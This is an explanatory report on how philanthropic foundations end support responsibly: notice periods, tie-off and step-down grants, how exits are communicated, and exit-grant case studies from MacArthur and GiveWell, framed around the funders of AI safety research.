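# How funders leave responsibly: notice periods, tie-off grants and transition support, and the record of AI safety funders

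## What a funder exit is and why funders leave

Philanthropic foundations give money to organizations and people, called grantees, through grants of a set amount, usually for a set time. A funder exits when it ends its support for a grantee, a programme of grants, or a whole field. A field is made up of the organizations, people and funders who work on one problem and have ties with one another. Examples include ocean conservation and AI safety, which is the research and policy work that aims to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

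A grantee with many funders may hardly notice when one leaves, but a grantee that draws most of its income from a single foundation faces a funding cliff, a sudden large fall in income with nothing to replace it. The effect also depends on the type of grant. A project grant pays only for a named piece of work, while general operating support can be spent on anything within the grantee's mission, including rent and salaries. An organization that loses a project grant can drop the project, but one that loses general operating support may have to lay off people whose work no other funder has agreed to pay for.

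Departing funders have some standard ways to make an exit easier for grantees. A common one is the tie-off grant (some funders call it an exit grant), a last grant made after the decision to leave that gives the grantee money and time to adjust. If this final funding shrinks in stages instead of stopping at once, it is a step-down. The notice period runs from the day the funder tells the grantee that support will end to the day of the last payment. Transition support is other help, such as introductions to foundations, matching offers or training. Ideally it leads to a successor funder, who takes over some or all of the cost.

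Definitions of a funder exit differ slightly. *When Shift Happens* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2025), written by three foundation officers, proposes a framework for responsible exits. Jaime Vazquez explained their definition in an interview with Grantmakers In Health, an association of health funders. They define an exit as an intentional withdrawal, which can involve ending not only funding but also a foundation's work convening a field or lending it the knowledge and voice of its staff. *Literature Review of Good Practice in Leaving Well* (Martens and Winslow, 2025), written by consultants for the foundation Porticus, separates planned exits from unexpected ones. It says an exit can be unexpected even when the contract runs its full course, because the grantee may have expected a renewal that was never promised in writing. The funder has paid everything it promised and may not think it is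 leaving anyone, while the grantee has hired staff on the assumption that the next grant would come.

### Embedded, organic and forced exits

The fullest classification of funder exits comes from ocean conservation. *Conceptualizing responsible exits in conservation philanthropy* (Le Cornu, Gruby and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews in 2019 and 2020 with 47 people who had experience of 36 foundations. Most of them were programme officers, the foundation staff who select and manage grants. In 2021 the researchers presented their preliminary results at an online workshop of 41 people, 32 of whom they had already interviewed. The paper sorts exits into three types according to what drives them.

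Embedded exits have a planned ending, often fixed at the start. Examples are a two-year grant that nobody expects the foundation to renew and an initiative with a set duration. Many interviewees did not regard these as exits, and some began by saying they had little experience to share.

Organic exits arise during the funding. A board changes its priorities, an evaluation disappoints, a programme officer's interests change, or the donor tires of the subject. Funders can also leave because a project reaches its goals early or another funder takes over part of the work. One interviewee argued on grounds of fairness that the foundation had picked a handful of lucky places and owed it to the planet to spread its money further.

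Forced exits come from events outside the foundation's direct control, such as a market crash, the death of a trustee or a request to leave a country. Everyone in the study who had been through one described it as painful. One participant, whose foundation dismantled a programme after a trustee died, recalled that there had been no process at all.

Exits of each type also vary in what ends, in scale and in degree. A funder may stop working in a place or on an issue, or it may end a particular project or its relationship with a grantee. Even when the money continues, a single programme officer's departure can amount to a "mini exit" if the successor brings different ideas. The researchers measure scale in time, geography and money, since closing a one-year project is different from ending twenty years of grants to many organizations. A complete exit ends both the funding and the contact. In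 a partial exit, the funder may scale back, leave an endowment behind, or stop paying but continue to give advice.

The typology sorts exits by how much control the funder had over events, which may not match how grantees experience them. An organic exit that a board decides on in one meeting can be as abrupt for the grantee as a forced one. Some of the sorting also looks arbitrary. Le Cornu and colleagues list a grantee's unsatisfactory performance as a cause of organic exits and a grantee's mismanagement of funds as a cause of forced ones, although the foundation chooses to stop in both cases. The classification still helps in judging a funder's conduct, because it bears on what the funder could have done. A foundation whose money vanished in a crash may have a good excuse for telling its grantees late, while one that fixed the end date years ago has none.

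### The usual causes

Other writers give similar reasons. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Kibbe, 2017), a study of more than a dozen exits, reports that changes of strategy often followed a change of chief executive or the wishes of a founder or board. Some foundations changed strategy because new data suggested a more promising approach, others because a mid-course evaluation recommended it. *Foundations Moving On* (GrantCraft, 2013), a practical guide for grant makers, adds shrinking assets, weak performance by the grantee, and political conditions that make further work impossible.

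Personal circumstances influence exits more than strategy papers would suggest. A foundation director told the guide's writers, Russell Kerkhoven and Rosien Herweijer, that a senior officer's retirement had allowed the foundation to end a programme. A manager elsewhere said their foundation decides whether to stay in a field whenever a programme officer's term ends. Another practitioner remarked that boards get more excited about new things.

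Funders would like to say they are leaving because the work succeeded, but this is uncommon. Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2026) write in *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* that social problems are rarely solved and that funders more often move on hoping to leave some momentum behind. Martens and Winslow report that, according to the literature, a funder should ideally leave only once the results are sure to last, and they add that there are few examples of this.

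A funder may also have more than one reason for ending a grant. One programme manager quoted by GrantCraft expected an across-the-board cut of about 25 percent and thought that phasing out every grant with performance problems might be enough to reach it. A grantee dropped this way would hear about its performance, even though the budget was the cause. This confusion matters because other funders notice who loses support and draw their own conclusions. Laila Bell told Grantmakers In Health that an exit sends a signal whether or not the funder intends it, and that people come up with their own explanations when the funder gives none. An organization that loses its grant because a funder's new president prefers another subject needs to be able to show that this was the reason.

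Two developments in philanthropy have made exits more frequent. The first is strategic philanthropy, in which a foundation sets its own goals, chooses a strategy based on evidence and funds it for a limited period. Kibbe described these time-limited initiatives as very popular, and Le Cornu and colleagues write that they lead to near-constant exits. If a foundation makes only three-year commitments and staggers them evenly, a third of its grantees reach the end of their funding every year.

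The other is the spend-down foundation, which plans to use up its assets and close instead of living off its investments. The Gates Foundation will close by 2045, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Is Bill Gates’s Long Goodbye a Win for Trust-Based Philanthropy?* (2025) reported. The smaller Leon Levine Foundation has given itself fifty years, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Is More Urgent Than Today?* (2025) described its decision as part of a growing desire among foundations to spend down. Such a foundation must eventually leave every grantee, but it knows the date in advance. Funders and grantees told Kibbe that exits they had expected from the outset were generally easier, though far from simple.

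### Where the advice comes from

Most of the practical advice on leaving well goes back to four publications. The oldest is GrantCraft's *The Effective Exit* (2007), a 32-page guide by Anne Mackinnon and Jan Jaffe that gathers the experience of foundations and consultants. It starts from the premise that exiting is normal, and advises grant makers to communicate clearly, strengthen the grantee as an organization and help it find new money. Much of it is practitioners' remarks and tools that foundations already used, such as a New York Foundation checklist for conversations with grantees as an exit approaches. One item on the checklist is whether the foundation's grant is a shrinking share of the grantee's budget.

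Petrovich's *Exiting Responsibly* (2011), funded by the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, shifted the focus from funders leaving single grantees to funders leaving whole fields. Kibbe calls it a rigorous cross-case study of the broad context in which funders leave. Petrovich found that leaving a field is normal for foundations, and that doing so with little notice and unclear reasons is "disconcertingly common".

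For the 2017 article, Kibbe, who worked at the S. D. Bechtel, Jr. Foundation, confidentially interviewed 19 people from foundations, grantees, intermediary organizations and consultancies. Each interviewee suggested other people to interview, and for some exits Kibbe heard more than one side. The study focuses on foundations that were leaving one major line of work but continuing to operate, as most AI safety funders that have withdrawn support have done.

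Bell and colleagues drew on earlier literature, focus groups, interviews with foundation staff and nonprofit leaders, and their own careers. They wrote partly because they were dissatisfied with what they had read. Stephanie Teleki told Grantmakers In Health that many existing frameworks dealt mainly or only with the funder's experience, so an exit might be considered good because it hadn't damaged the foundation's reputation. The seven principles Bell and colleagues propose range from telling grantees at the start when the foundation might leave to publishing, after the exit, what the foundation learned.

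All of this is expert opinion and recollection. None of the four publications was designed to test outcomes, for instance by comparing the survival of similar grantees with and without a long notice period. People who agree to talk about an exit, or whom a colleague recommends for an interview, may have handled theirs better than most. The publications also build on one another, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Le Cornu and colleagues, who collected 52 recommended practices of their own, say they heard only from donors. The Packard Foundation and Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies, two of the funders whose staff took part, also paid for the research. Even basic facts about exits are scarce, as the Johnson Center for Philanthropy's *Foundation Exits* (2019) noted before reporting its own small survey. One reason, Vazquez said in the Grantmakers In Health interview,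 is that the effects appear in the middle and long term and the field rarely goes back to measure them.

Nearly everyone Kibbe interviewed strongly recommended planning the exit on the day of entry, but virtually none of the funders had done it. The recommendation may still be right, but it comes from hindsight. The points on which funders criticized their own conduct, such as the damage done when a foundation had made itself indispensable, deserve more weight, as do those on which grantees and funders agreed.

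### What a funder may fairly claim

A grant does not entitle an organization to another one. A foundation that could never leave would be unable to respond to new evidence or a new problem, and it would have good reason to avoid untried organizations. Careful exits also use money that could go to other work. Kibbe observed that foundations set aside or delayed other opportunities while they paid for final grants to organizations outside their new strategy. Petrovich goes further and allows a quick exit when the funder judges that its work in a field is having no impact. But this exception relies on the funder's own judgment, and the people best placed to dispute that judgment are about to lose their income.

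Grantees carry some of the responsibility. Those who had lost a major funder advised others to accept that even the staunchest supporter may leave, and to avoid depending on one or a few funders. The advice is sound but sometimes impossible to follow. A young field may have only one large funder, and several foundations in Kibbe's study had created the organizations that later could not manage without them.

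Some of the donors at Le Cornu's workshop asked why foundations assume that they must leave, and argued for long-term commitment instead. Kibbe offers a more usable standard, tying the difficulty of an exit to how central a role the funder chose, how far its money outweighed everyone else's, and how far the length of its support fell short of what people had expected. The more central the role, Kibbe suggests, the more responsibility the funder should take. On this view, the obligation comes from dependence and expectations that the funder helped to create, so a foundation that built a field owes far more than one that gave a single small project grant and promised nothing, which owes little beyond a clear letter.

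### Who funds AI safety

AI safety is near the demanding end of that scale because much of its philanthropic money has long come from one source, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It investigates possible grants and recommends them to Good Ventures and other donors. An exit can therefore start with the staff, who may decide that a grantee no longer merits support, or with the donors, who may decline to fund a whole area that the staff would have continued. Other donors have joined, giving more than $300 million over about two years, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in November 2025 that most of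 it went to global health. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) names funders outside this partnership, including employees of the leading AI companies, the OpenAI Foundation and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz, too, hold much of their wealth in AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could force several funders to cut back at once. The Long-Term Future Fund has also supported AI safety work, as did the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

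Five questions make it possible to compare the exits of these funders:

- How much notice did the grantees get, counted from a clear statement that support would end? Hints do not help anyone to plan a budget.
- What reasons did the funder give, and could a grantee repeat them to another foundation?
- What final money did it provide, and how freely could the grantee spend it?
- What help did it offer towards other funders?
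- What follow-up was there? A funder that never asks what became of its former grantees cannot know whether it left them well.

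## Deciding to leave and giving notice

How much notice a grantee gets depends largely on what has already happened inside the foundation. Usually the board or the donor decides to leave, the staff learn of the decision and tell the grantees, and the foundation then announces it publicly. The last payment may come months or years later. Unless the foundation moves that final date, a delay at any earlier step leaves the grantee less time to prepare.

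### From the decision to the last payment

The people who decide to end funding often don't know the grantees. Participants in a workshop held by Le Cornu and colleagues said that boards choose to exit while programme officers have little control over when or why, and that this makes it harder to leave well. The gap between decision-makers and grantees is wider when the donor and the staff belong to different organizations. In 2024, for example, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several areas, and Open Philanthropy had to tell the grantees.

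A board can seek outside advice and consult grantees before it votes on whether to leave. In one of Kibbe's cases, a foundation's new leaders wanted to end an initiative after five years to make room for their own plans. After an outside evaluation recommended staying, they continued with a smaller programme. Another foundation included grantees in its planning and adopted a five-year ramp-down in response to their comments.

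Some boards decide to leave without deciding what the exit should achieve. One funder told Kibbe that they had asked many colleagues whether the aim was to attract other money or just to wrap up the work, and that planning was hard until they had settled this. Grantees also need to know the aim, because it determines whether they should look for new funders or finish the project.

Foundation staff may learn of an exit very late. At one foundation, a tight budget, a staff reorganization and shifting priorities led the board to drop a line of work that had built up a field. Staff found out about three weeks before a conference where they would see all the grantees, and had to tell them immediately that their funding would end. An employee surprised by a sudden decision to defund an initiative said the foundation had never fixed the terms of its support and different people had heard different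 things. The employee had no time to research an exit and no colleague to think it through with, and described the planning as "a bit off-the-cuff".

In the worst mismatch in Kibbe's study, a board committed to an initiative for five years, after which its future would depend on the foundation's priorities. The staff believed in a ten-year initiative, and grantees thought they were part of one. When the board declined to renew, the work lost half the time people had planned for. A foundation executive reported that only two of the ten grantees had been able to continue the work as envisioned. Some of the other eight might have been unable to continue even with a consistent message, because they would still have lost the money, but they would not have planned around five years of funding that the board had never approved.

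Drawing on a study of government donors, Martens and Winslow distinguish a funder's legal commitments, which are in the contract, from its ethical ones, which come from expectations it has encouraged. By that standard, the foundation had broken its ethical commitments even though it had kept its contracts. A board that doesn't want to be bound by what every programme officer says has reason to make sure the officers know what it has decided, since grantees have no way of checking.

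The next failure is telling grantees too little. One of Kibbe's funders shared hardly any information until the final stages, partly because more money might still have come in, and could say only that certain grantees "possibly" knew. A participant in the study by Le Cornu and colleagues described a friend who ran a nonprofit and had become desperate because a major funder kept answering "maybe". *Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) draws on interviews with 30 leaders from 17 foundations. In it, a Mott Foundation representative says that a funder may answer yes, no or "we don't know", but must never create false hope with a "maybe". "We don't know" and "maybe" can describe the same facts, but a grantee who hears "we don't know" is more likely to plan for a no.

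In an article about a group of funders' experience, excerpted by Giving Compass, Sharon Bissell, Richard Christel and Michael Jarvis call it crucial to tell grantees directly and personally that a funder is leaving before any announcement. They add that other funders in the field also want early notice. One reason is that some grants require matching funds. If a second foundation gives only on condition that the grantee raises an equal sum elsewhere, the grantee can lose both grants when the first funder leaves. The article suggests that the second foundation allow a grace period.

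Even after a clear announcement, grantees can misread a funder's plans. A leader at the Annie E. Casey Foundation warned Cao Yu and colleagues that foundations often do more at the end of an initiative even as they prepare to leave, and grantees may take the extra activity as a sign that the funder is staying. Norris (2018) reports in *210 Goodbyes*, which draws on about 210 final grants, that a good proportion of grantees keep asking for more after the funder has said no. Norris therefore advises writing "final grant" in the agreement and having the grantee acknowledge it. Fundraising staff change jobs often, and a newcomer who finds no record of the conversation will naturally apply again.

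### How long the notice should be

Recommended notice periods range from a few months to several years. Some of the difference disappears when advance warning is considered separately from funding. Warning lets a grantee look for other funders, postpone a lease or leave a post vacant, and funding pays salaries while it does so. One grantee quoted in Candid's *What Grantees Wish Grantmakers Knew about Exiting* said that a budget to help with the transition "really helps".

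Suppose a foundation decides six months into a two-year grant that it will not renew. If it tells the grantee that week, the grantee has eighteen months' warning and the foundation spends nothing beyond the existing grant, so even a foundation with no money for final grants can do this. If it waits until the last month and then adds a one-year final grant, it spends another year's money and gives thirteen months' warning. The grantee gets more money this way, but for most of the original grant it plans as if renewal were still possible.

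Norris found that funders usually paid the final grant in full when the agreement was signed. If notice is measured to the last payment, a grantee that learns of the exit that day has none, although it may have money for more than a year. In such cases it makes more sense to measure notice to the date when the money should run out.

One of Kibbe's interviewees gave the shortest recommendation, saying that notice four months into the second year of a two-year project can sometimes be enough. Nwamaka Agbo, who directs the Kataly Foundation, gave a longer minimum in *The Best and Worst Ways Foundations End Funding Relationships* (Inside Philanthropy, 2023). The table compares these recommendations with those of Norris, Petrovich, and Bell and colleagues. Petrovich studied exits from whole fields, and Martens and Winslow report the figure.

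| Source | Recommended length | What the period covers |
|---|---|---|
| Kibbe's interviewee | About eight months, sometimes | Warning before a two-year project ends |
| Agbo, in Inside Philanthropy | At least one year | Warning before a foundation changes direction |
| Norris | At least one year, preferably two | Conversations before the exit |
| Bell and colleagues | At least one year | A step-down, wherever possible |
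| Petrovich, in Martens and Winslow | Three to four years | The whole exit, with continued support |

The figures also differ because some grantees depend more on the grant than others. A project can end when its funding does, but an organization that pays its rent from the grant has to replace the income. *Making a Graceful Exit*, by the consultant David La Piana in Stanford Social Innovation Review, says this often takes two years or more. For such an organization, one year's notice with no final grant leaves a gap of a year or longer that it must cover from reserves or by cutting staff. The MacArthur Foundation's guide to ending a strategy similarly describes about a year's notice as typical only for work that can stop without catastrophic disruption.

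The study of government donors that Martens and Winslow cite supports a longer exit when the donor supplies more than half of the money, has been building institutions, is involved in slow policy change, or works in a field with few other donors. Writers disagree about whether the age of the relationship should also count. One evaluation of a charity's exits recommends more time for older partnerships because they are more complex, while another author gives more weight to the grantee's capacity and its other funding opportunities. The second view is more convincing where money is the issue. A foundation that has paid three percent of a museum's budget for twenty years can leave quickly, but a two-year-old research group that gets nearly all of its money from one foundation needs more time.

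Some evidence supports the longer periods. A report for Sida, the Swedish government's aid agency, compared exits from five countries and found that phase-outs of two years or less lacked meaningful consultation. When the C&A Foundation left Brazil, its grantees used a three-year period to approach other funders, improve their finances and qualify for new grants. But funders that allow more time may also be more careful in other ways, so we can't tell from these cases how much the time itself helped. Long exits can also cause problems. During one in Malawi, circumstances changed enough to make the decision to leave look doubtful, and opponents had time to undermine it.

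A year's notice seems a reasonable normal minimum for any grantee that would have to cut staff, and two years or more if the funder supplies most of its income. Even then, grantees may feel they had less notice than the funder meant to give. In the Johnson Center for Philanthropy's survey, grantees reported less notice than foundations did.

### Telling grantees early or late

Bell and colleagues list when to tell grantees about an exit among the problems they could not solve. If a foundation tells them too early, it can cause needless stress, and if it waits too long, they cannot plan or recover. The case for waiting is strongest while the board is undecided, because a warning can harm grantees even if the board then votes to stay. Employees who hear that their organization's main funder may leave can start applying for other jobs, and other donors may hold back until they know whether the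 organization will survive.

A representative of the Ford Foundation told Cao Yu and colleagues that there is "a price to transparency". The representative said the hardest time was the middle of the process, when the foundation could only tell groups that it did not know whether it would fund them again, but still wanted those groups to have access to the discussion.

Late notice can leave a grantee no time to respond. The magazine *Pacific Standard* relied almost entirely on one publisher, SAGE, and its controlling owner for its $3.5 million annual budget. Its editor said the magazine had repeatedly been told that it was doing better than expected and had a long-term commitment. Inside Philanthropy reports that its closure was announced on August 7, 2019, and its last day was August 16. Nine days was too short to replace the money by appealing to readers or another foundation.

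Grantees who have been through an exit tend to prefer early news, even when it is incomplete. One told Kibbe that a foundation should let grantees know that it is going through the process and does not yet know what the outcome will be. Stephanie Teleki told Grantmakers In Health that partners appreciate a funder who says it doesn't know, explains its current thinking and asks what worries them. These views are retrospective, and someone who has lost a grant will naturally wish they had known sooner. But the views still deserve more weight than a funder's belief that silence is kinder, because silence also spares the funder an awkward conversation.

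A funder may not be able to keep a possible exit quiet, because grantees may notice when programme staff who know their portfolio is under review start giving vague answers. Martens and Winslow warn that rumours without a formal message damage the exit. They describe foundations that held town hall meetings to prevent speculation or set up an email address for anonymous questions.

Early consultation works better when it has an end date. Martens and Winslow cite a warning that an overlong consultation can undermine trust among a funder's own staff. They contrast it with EveryChild, a British charity that closed its operations and issued principles for its exits within a month of the decision. Inside Philanthropy praised Julia Stasch, then president of the MacArthur Foundation, for restructuring decisively in 2015, which spared grantees a long wait while the board deliberated. A foundation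 can combine the two approaches by telling its most dependent grantees privately that a review has begun and when the board will vote. Those grantees can then avoid signing a five-year lease, for example, before they know the outcome.

In 2012, one foundation in Kibbe's study gathered its grantees and committed to four more years. It opened the meeting with a panel of staff who answered any question. It asked the grantees where to spend more and where to withdraw, and its final grants largely followed their advice. Not everyone was happy, but the funder thought the grantees could better understand its position.

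### What the message should contain

According to Candid's *Communicating Clearly With Grantees*, grantees want to know why the grant is ending, when it will end and whether more funding is possible. Norris would also tell them what the foundation still offers besides money, such as referrals, and how to ask for it. A useful letter therefore includes the date and amount of the last payment, a plain statement of whether the grantee may apply again, and the name of someone who will answer questions.

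Foundations most often fudge their reason for leaving. When the NoVo Foundation wound down much of its funding for women and girls in 2020, its founders seemed to blame a fall in the value of its shares, but they also wrote of deep reflection and a new chapter. Inside Philanthropy calls the explanation muddied and describes a swift backlash. Those statements would not have let a grantee tell another funder whether NoVo had run short of money or changed its mind about the work.

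When a foundation leaves without giving a reason, outsiders easily take the exit as a judgment on the grantee, since the foundation has read the grantee's reports and perhaps seen its accounts. La Piana notes that a grantee may also lose the credibility that came with an established funder's support. Agbo says that grantees who get no explanation easily blame themselves. During MacArthur's restructuring, the staff stressed that the decisions reflected where the foundation wanted to invest, not anyone's poor performance.

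If a foundation also gives that reassurance to grantees it is dropping for poor work, the reassurance becomes useless to the others. The foundation should tell the poor performers the reason privately and share the evidence. INTRAC's *During the exit/transition*, a guide from a British organization that trains and advises charities, notes that evidence helps partners understand a decision even when they don't fully accept it. The other grantees should get a letter they can show to others, stating that performance was not the reason.

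The chief executive is usually the best person to tell a heavily dependent grantee that its funding will end. A programme officer did not make the decision, may disagree with it, and can easily slip into remarks such as "If it were up to me", which Candid warns against. Such remarks give the grantee good reason to appeal to someone more senior. An executive who speaks for the board can give the actual reason, and the grantee has no one higher to appeal to. One executive told Kibbe that "just showing up" made a real difference, though the change was still hard.

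Martens and Winslow found agreement that senior leaders must be involved, but little about how foundations choose who tells grantees. An executive with three hundred grantees cannot call them all, and the programme officer will know far more about each one. The executive could call the most dependent grantees and sign the letter to the rest, with programme officers following up soon afterwards. They all need to work from an agreed account. Norris recommends shared scripts and a record of the plan that any employee can consult when a grantee calls.

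### Exit terms in the first grant

Much of this would be easier if funder and grantee had discussed the ending when the funding began. Kibbe's interviewees recommended doing so, but hardly any of the funders had. This is understandable, because nobody knows in the first months whether the work will succeed. GrantCraft acknowledges in its 2007 guide, as summarized by Martens and Winslow, that a grantee's needs at the end are hard to foresee. It still recommends raising the subject as early as possible, for instance in the middle of a funding phase. One grant maker quoted in the guide said that an exit plan is useful once it "can be named, even if it isn't precise".

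Some foundations tell grantees that their support is temporary. The California Health Care Foundation sometimes enters a field as a seed funder for five to ten years and tries to make that role clear. Kataly, which plans to spend all its money within 10 to 15 years of its founding in 2018, tells new grantees that their first grant will be the largest and may be the only one. It talks each year with grantees on multiyear grants about how much time is left and whether renewal is possible.

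The simplest approach is to set an end date, but this can end good work at an arbitrary moment. A funder may instead promise to stay until the work reaches a goal. Martens and Winslow report that goals are often hard to reach within a set period, and that measuring impact for this purpose can create perverse incentives. A grantee has a reason to understate its success if succeeding will end its funding, and to overstate it if it must meet targets to keep the money.

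Neither kind of term protects a grantee if a new president changes course. A promise of minimum notice could, because a foundation can make it without knowing when it will leave. In the first agreement, the foundation can commit to giving a year's warning and stating its reasons in writing. It could also promise a final grant to a grantee that depends on the money. The board would have to approve these terms and perhaps set money aside for them, which would also show the staff how long the board had actually committed to stay.

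## Tie-off grants: size, length and conditions

A foundation making a final grant has to decide what the grant is for, because the purpose affects both the sum and the terms. Nearly all the funders in Kibbe's study made such grants after deciding to leave. Some only wanted to give the grantee time to replace the money, while others attached specific goals. A research group that hopes to survive needs enough to pay salaries while it looks for other funders. A project that will close needs enough to finish its work, publish the results and pay its staff what it owes them.

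### The terms of the grant

A sensible starting point for the amount is the income the grantee will lose each month and the number of months it will probably need to replace it. Repeating the last grant, or a fraction of it, is easiest but ignores how much the grantee depends on the money. The Legal Action Center, an American group that works on criminal justice and drug policy, received about $350,000 a year from the Open Society Foundations. Inside Philanthropy reports that this was about 5 percent of its budget, and that its head still expected the money to be hard to replace. An organization that depended almost entirely on the same $350,000 might have to close.

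The funder also has to choose between level payments and payments that shrink over time. The funders Kibbe interviewed advise reducing support gradually over several years whenever possible. Shrinking payments push the grantee to cut costs or raise money while it still has income, whereas level payments let it put this off until the last month. But reductions that begin immediately can do harm, because new grants take time to arrive. A grantee that receives the whole sum at the start can spread it as it likes, provided the agreement doesn't make it spend everything by a fixed date.

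Kibbe found that funders and grantees were most satisfied when final grants were generous and flexible. Satisfaction is weak evidence, since any grantee prefers more money with fewer conditions. But flexibility is also practical, because nobody knows at the time of the exit which costs will come up. The grantee may need a fundraiser, a lawyer to end a lease, or severance pay. If the final grant covers only the old project, the grantee must continue work that other funders may not want to support and can't use the money to change course. A restriction is reasonable when the funder wants something specific finished, such as a study or the handover of a service to a government.

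One large foundation in Kibbe's study combined flexible final grants with money for training and organizational development, and paid for grantees to meet without the foundation present. It also helped them write press releases for their own fundraising. Spending on organizational development had mixed results elsewhere, and some of it distracted grantees more than it helped them. Funders who had spent heavily on it concluded that grantees should decide what they needed. These funders also warned against reserving the last grant for fundraising, because they thought the fundraising would almost certainly come too late.

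When a funder leaves because of poor results, Bridgespan's *Saying Goodbye* (2016), a short guide for donors, suggests a generous "goodbye" grant to help the grantee improve. This is sensible if the funder can name a problem that money would fix. If the funder thinks the organization can't do the work, it would do better to pay for an orderly closure.

Some final funding is meant to last beyond the exit. A funder can let the grantee keep part of the grant as a reserve, to spend only if other income falls through. Bridgespan also mentions loans to cover the time between old and new funding. A loan suits a grantee that has a firm promise of new money, but without one, the grantee takes on debt on top of its shortfall. An endowment, which the grantee invests to live on the returns, costs far more than an ordinary tie-off grant. To draw $1.2 million a year at 5 percent, an organization needs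 $24 million, or twenty years of its current funding.

### Which grantees get what

A foundation leaving dozens of grantees needs a rule for treating them differently. In the MacArthur Foundation's guide, staff wind down a strategy in one of three ways:

- An "end" is for networks, infrastructure or projects that will not face catastrophic disruption if funding stops, and for time-limited rounds of grants that are finishing anyway. Staff typically announce it about a year ahead.
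- An "exit", which MacArthur defines more narrowly than most writers, follows a plan to limit the harm to grantees and may take two to three years. Reasons for it include a strategy that has used up its time and budget, has met its goals or is going badly.
- A "legacy" phase typically lasts two to five years. It is meant to secure what the strategy achieved, for example by publishing research or paying for infrastructure on which other funders can build.

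During an exit or a legacy phase, staff may add a "capstone", a time-limited project that brings the work to a close.

Julia Stasch, MacArthur's former president, described the system slightly differently to Inside Philanthropy. She counted the capstone as one of four approaches and tied each more closely to the kind of grantee. MacArthur would simply end support for early-stage work or specific proposals, but not for groups that relied on general operating support. Groups with longer relationships would get multi-year tie-off grants, and MacArthur would settle the length and amount in close consultation with them. Legacy grants would last three or four years, and the foundation might spend more on them than it had before. In Mexico, a capstone investment backed grantees who wanted midwifery to have a prominent place in the national healthcare strategy.

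The test of catastrophic disruption makes the foundation's staff look at the grantee's situation, which a rule based only on the grant's size or age would not, but it still leaves the judgment to them. Before an exit, the MacArthur guide requires staff to list every current grant and mark those for general operating support, those to anchor institutions and those that go back ten years or more. They must also set out the risks to grantees and propose spending for each year. Unlike the New York Foundation's older checklist, the guide does not cover the foundation's share of each grantee's budget, which would show more directly how hard the loss will be.

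Final grants also draw on the money a foundation needs for its new plans. One large foundation in Kibbe's study had decided to make larger and longer grants to fewer organizations, so it had to leave many old grantees gradually. To pay for this, every unit gave up 25 percent of its budget to a central transition fund. Staff then applied to the fund for one or more grants for organizations they knew they would be leaving.

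With this arrangement, a programme officer does not have to take an old grantee's final grant out of the budget for a new one. It also spreads the cost to units that are not ending support for any grantee. However, other grantees may get less because of exits unrelated to them, and the size of a final grant may depend on how well an officer argues for it. The interviewee who described the fund acknowledged the effect on budgets but called the fund a respectful way to treat grantees.

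Other funders have set aside comparable sums. According to Inside Philanthropy, the Open Society Foundations expected to spend $400 million on tie-off grants of up to 18 months when they restructured in 2021. That was about a third of their annual spending. A local funder in Kibbe's study left a neighbourhood initiative so slowly that for several years it paid out more than the 5 percent minimum for American foundations. Bissell, Jarvis and Christel (2021) report in *Heading for the Exit?* that a consensus in favour of multi-year tie-off grants is emerging among members of their funders' group, and that some donors even raise their annual spending at the end.

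### How GiveWell sizes its exit grants

GiveWell, the charity evaluator, publishes the reasoning behind its grants, including the exit grants it makes when it stops supporting a programme. GiveWell (2023) typically aims to provide at least two years of funding from the decision to leave, though it may choose a shorter period. It says grantees have found this a reasonable time to plan a transition. The size of an exit grant therefore depends on what the programme costs and how much of the period existing grants already cover.

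In June 2023, GiveWell gave $1.5 million to Unlimit Health, a charity that supports treatment for parasitic worms. The earlier grant ran until March 2024, and the new one extended the work in Burundi and Mauritania for two years, to March 2026, so the programmes had 33 months of funding from the date of the decision. Almost all the money was for treatment, but about $40,000 was for planning how the two countries might pay for the work themselves. GiveWell also let the charity spend about $190,000 left over from an earlier grant on a survey of infections in Mauritania, which could help the programme direct treatment to the places with the greatest need if it later had less money.

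A much smaller case follows the same pattern. In 2019 GiveWell recommended a two-year grant of $170,000 to pay a research assistant for Ted Miguel, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley. GiveWell's *UC Berkeley — Research Support Exit Grant* (2020) records a final $88,000 for one more year, which was half the first grant plus a small cost-of-living adjustment. If the first grant began when GiveWell recommended it, the assistant had nearly two years of funding left at the time of the exit grant.

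GiveWell has also made a grant before deciding whether to leave. In September 2024 it recommended about $2.7 million to provide malaria medicine to children in five districts of Karamoja, Uganda, in 2025 and 2026. According to GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention in Karamoja, Uganda in 2025-26* (2025), the funder would decide by mid-2025 whether to renew, and if it did not, this would serve as the exit grant. The dates suited the most likely successor, the Global Fund, an international health funder that already paid for the medicine in four neighbouring districts. Its next round of grants would cover 2027 to 2029, and national malaria programmes would start applying in 2025. A grant that ended six months earlier might have saved money but left the children without medicine until the Global Fund could take over.

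The largest of these arrangements was part of the original grant. In January 2022, GiveWell recommended up to $64.7 million for the charity Evidence Action to run chlorine dispensers, which people in rural Kenya, Malawi and Uganda use to treat their drinking water. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Dispensers for Safe Water program* says that $15.9 million of this, about a quarter, was an exit grant for Malawi and Uganda. GiveWell would release this money only if it ended its support and Evidence Action then decided to close the programme.

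This exit grant was meant to pay for closing the programme properly. Evidence Action planned to spend about eleven months warning governments and communities and helping them consider other sources of safe water. It would then spend another nine or ten months removing dispensers that nobody would maintain, ending contracts and paying severance. A sum based only on the cost of running the dispensers would have left out much of this work. GiveWell acknowledged that it had no general principles for exit grants and was unsure how long this one should last.

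The package included no exit grant for Kenya, where GiveWell had considered the programme less cost-effective from the start. GiveWell decided in August 2024 not to renew the Kenyan funding, which expired at the end of that year, according to its *Lookback* on the dispensers. The four months between decision and expiry were well short of GiveWell's usual two years, even though Kenya was the country where it could most easily have foreseen an exit.

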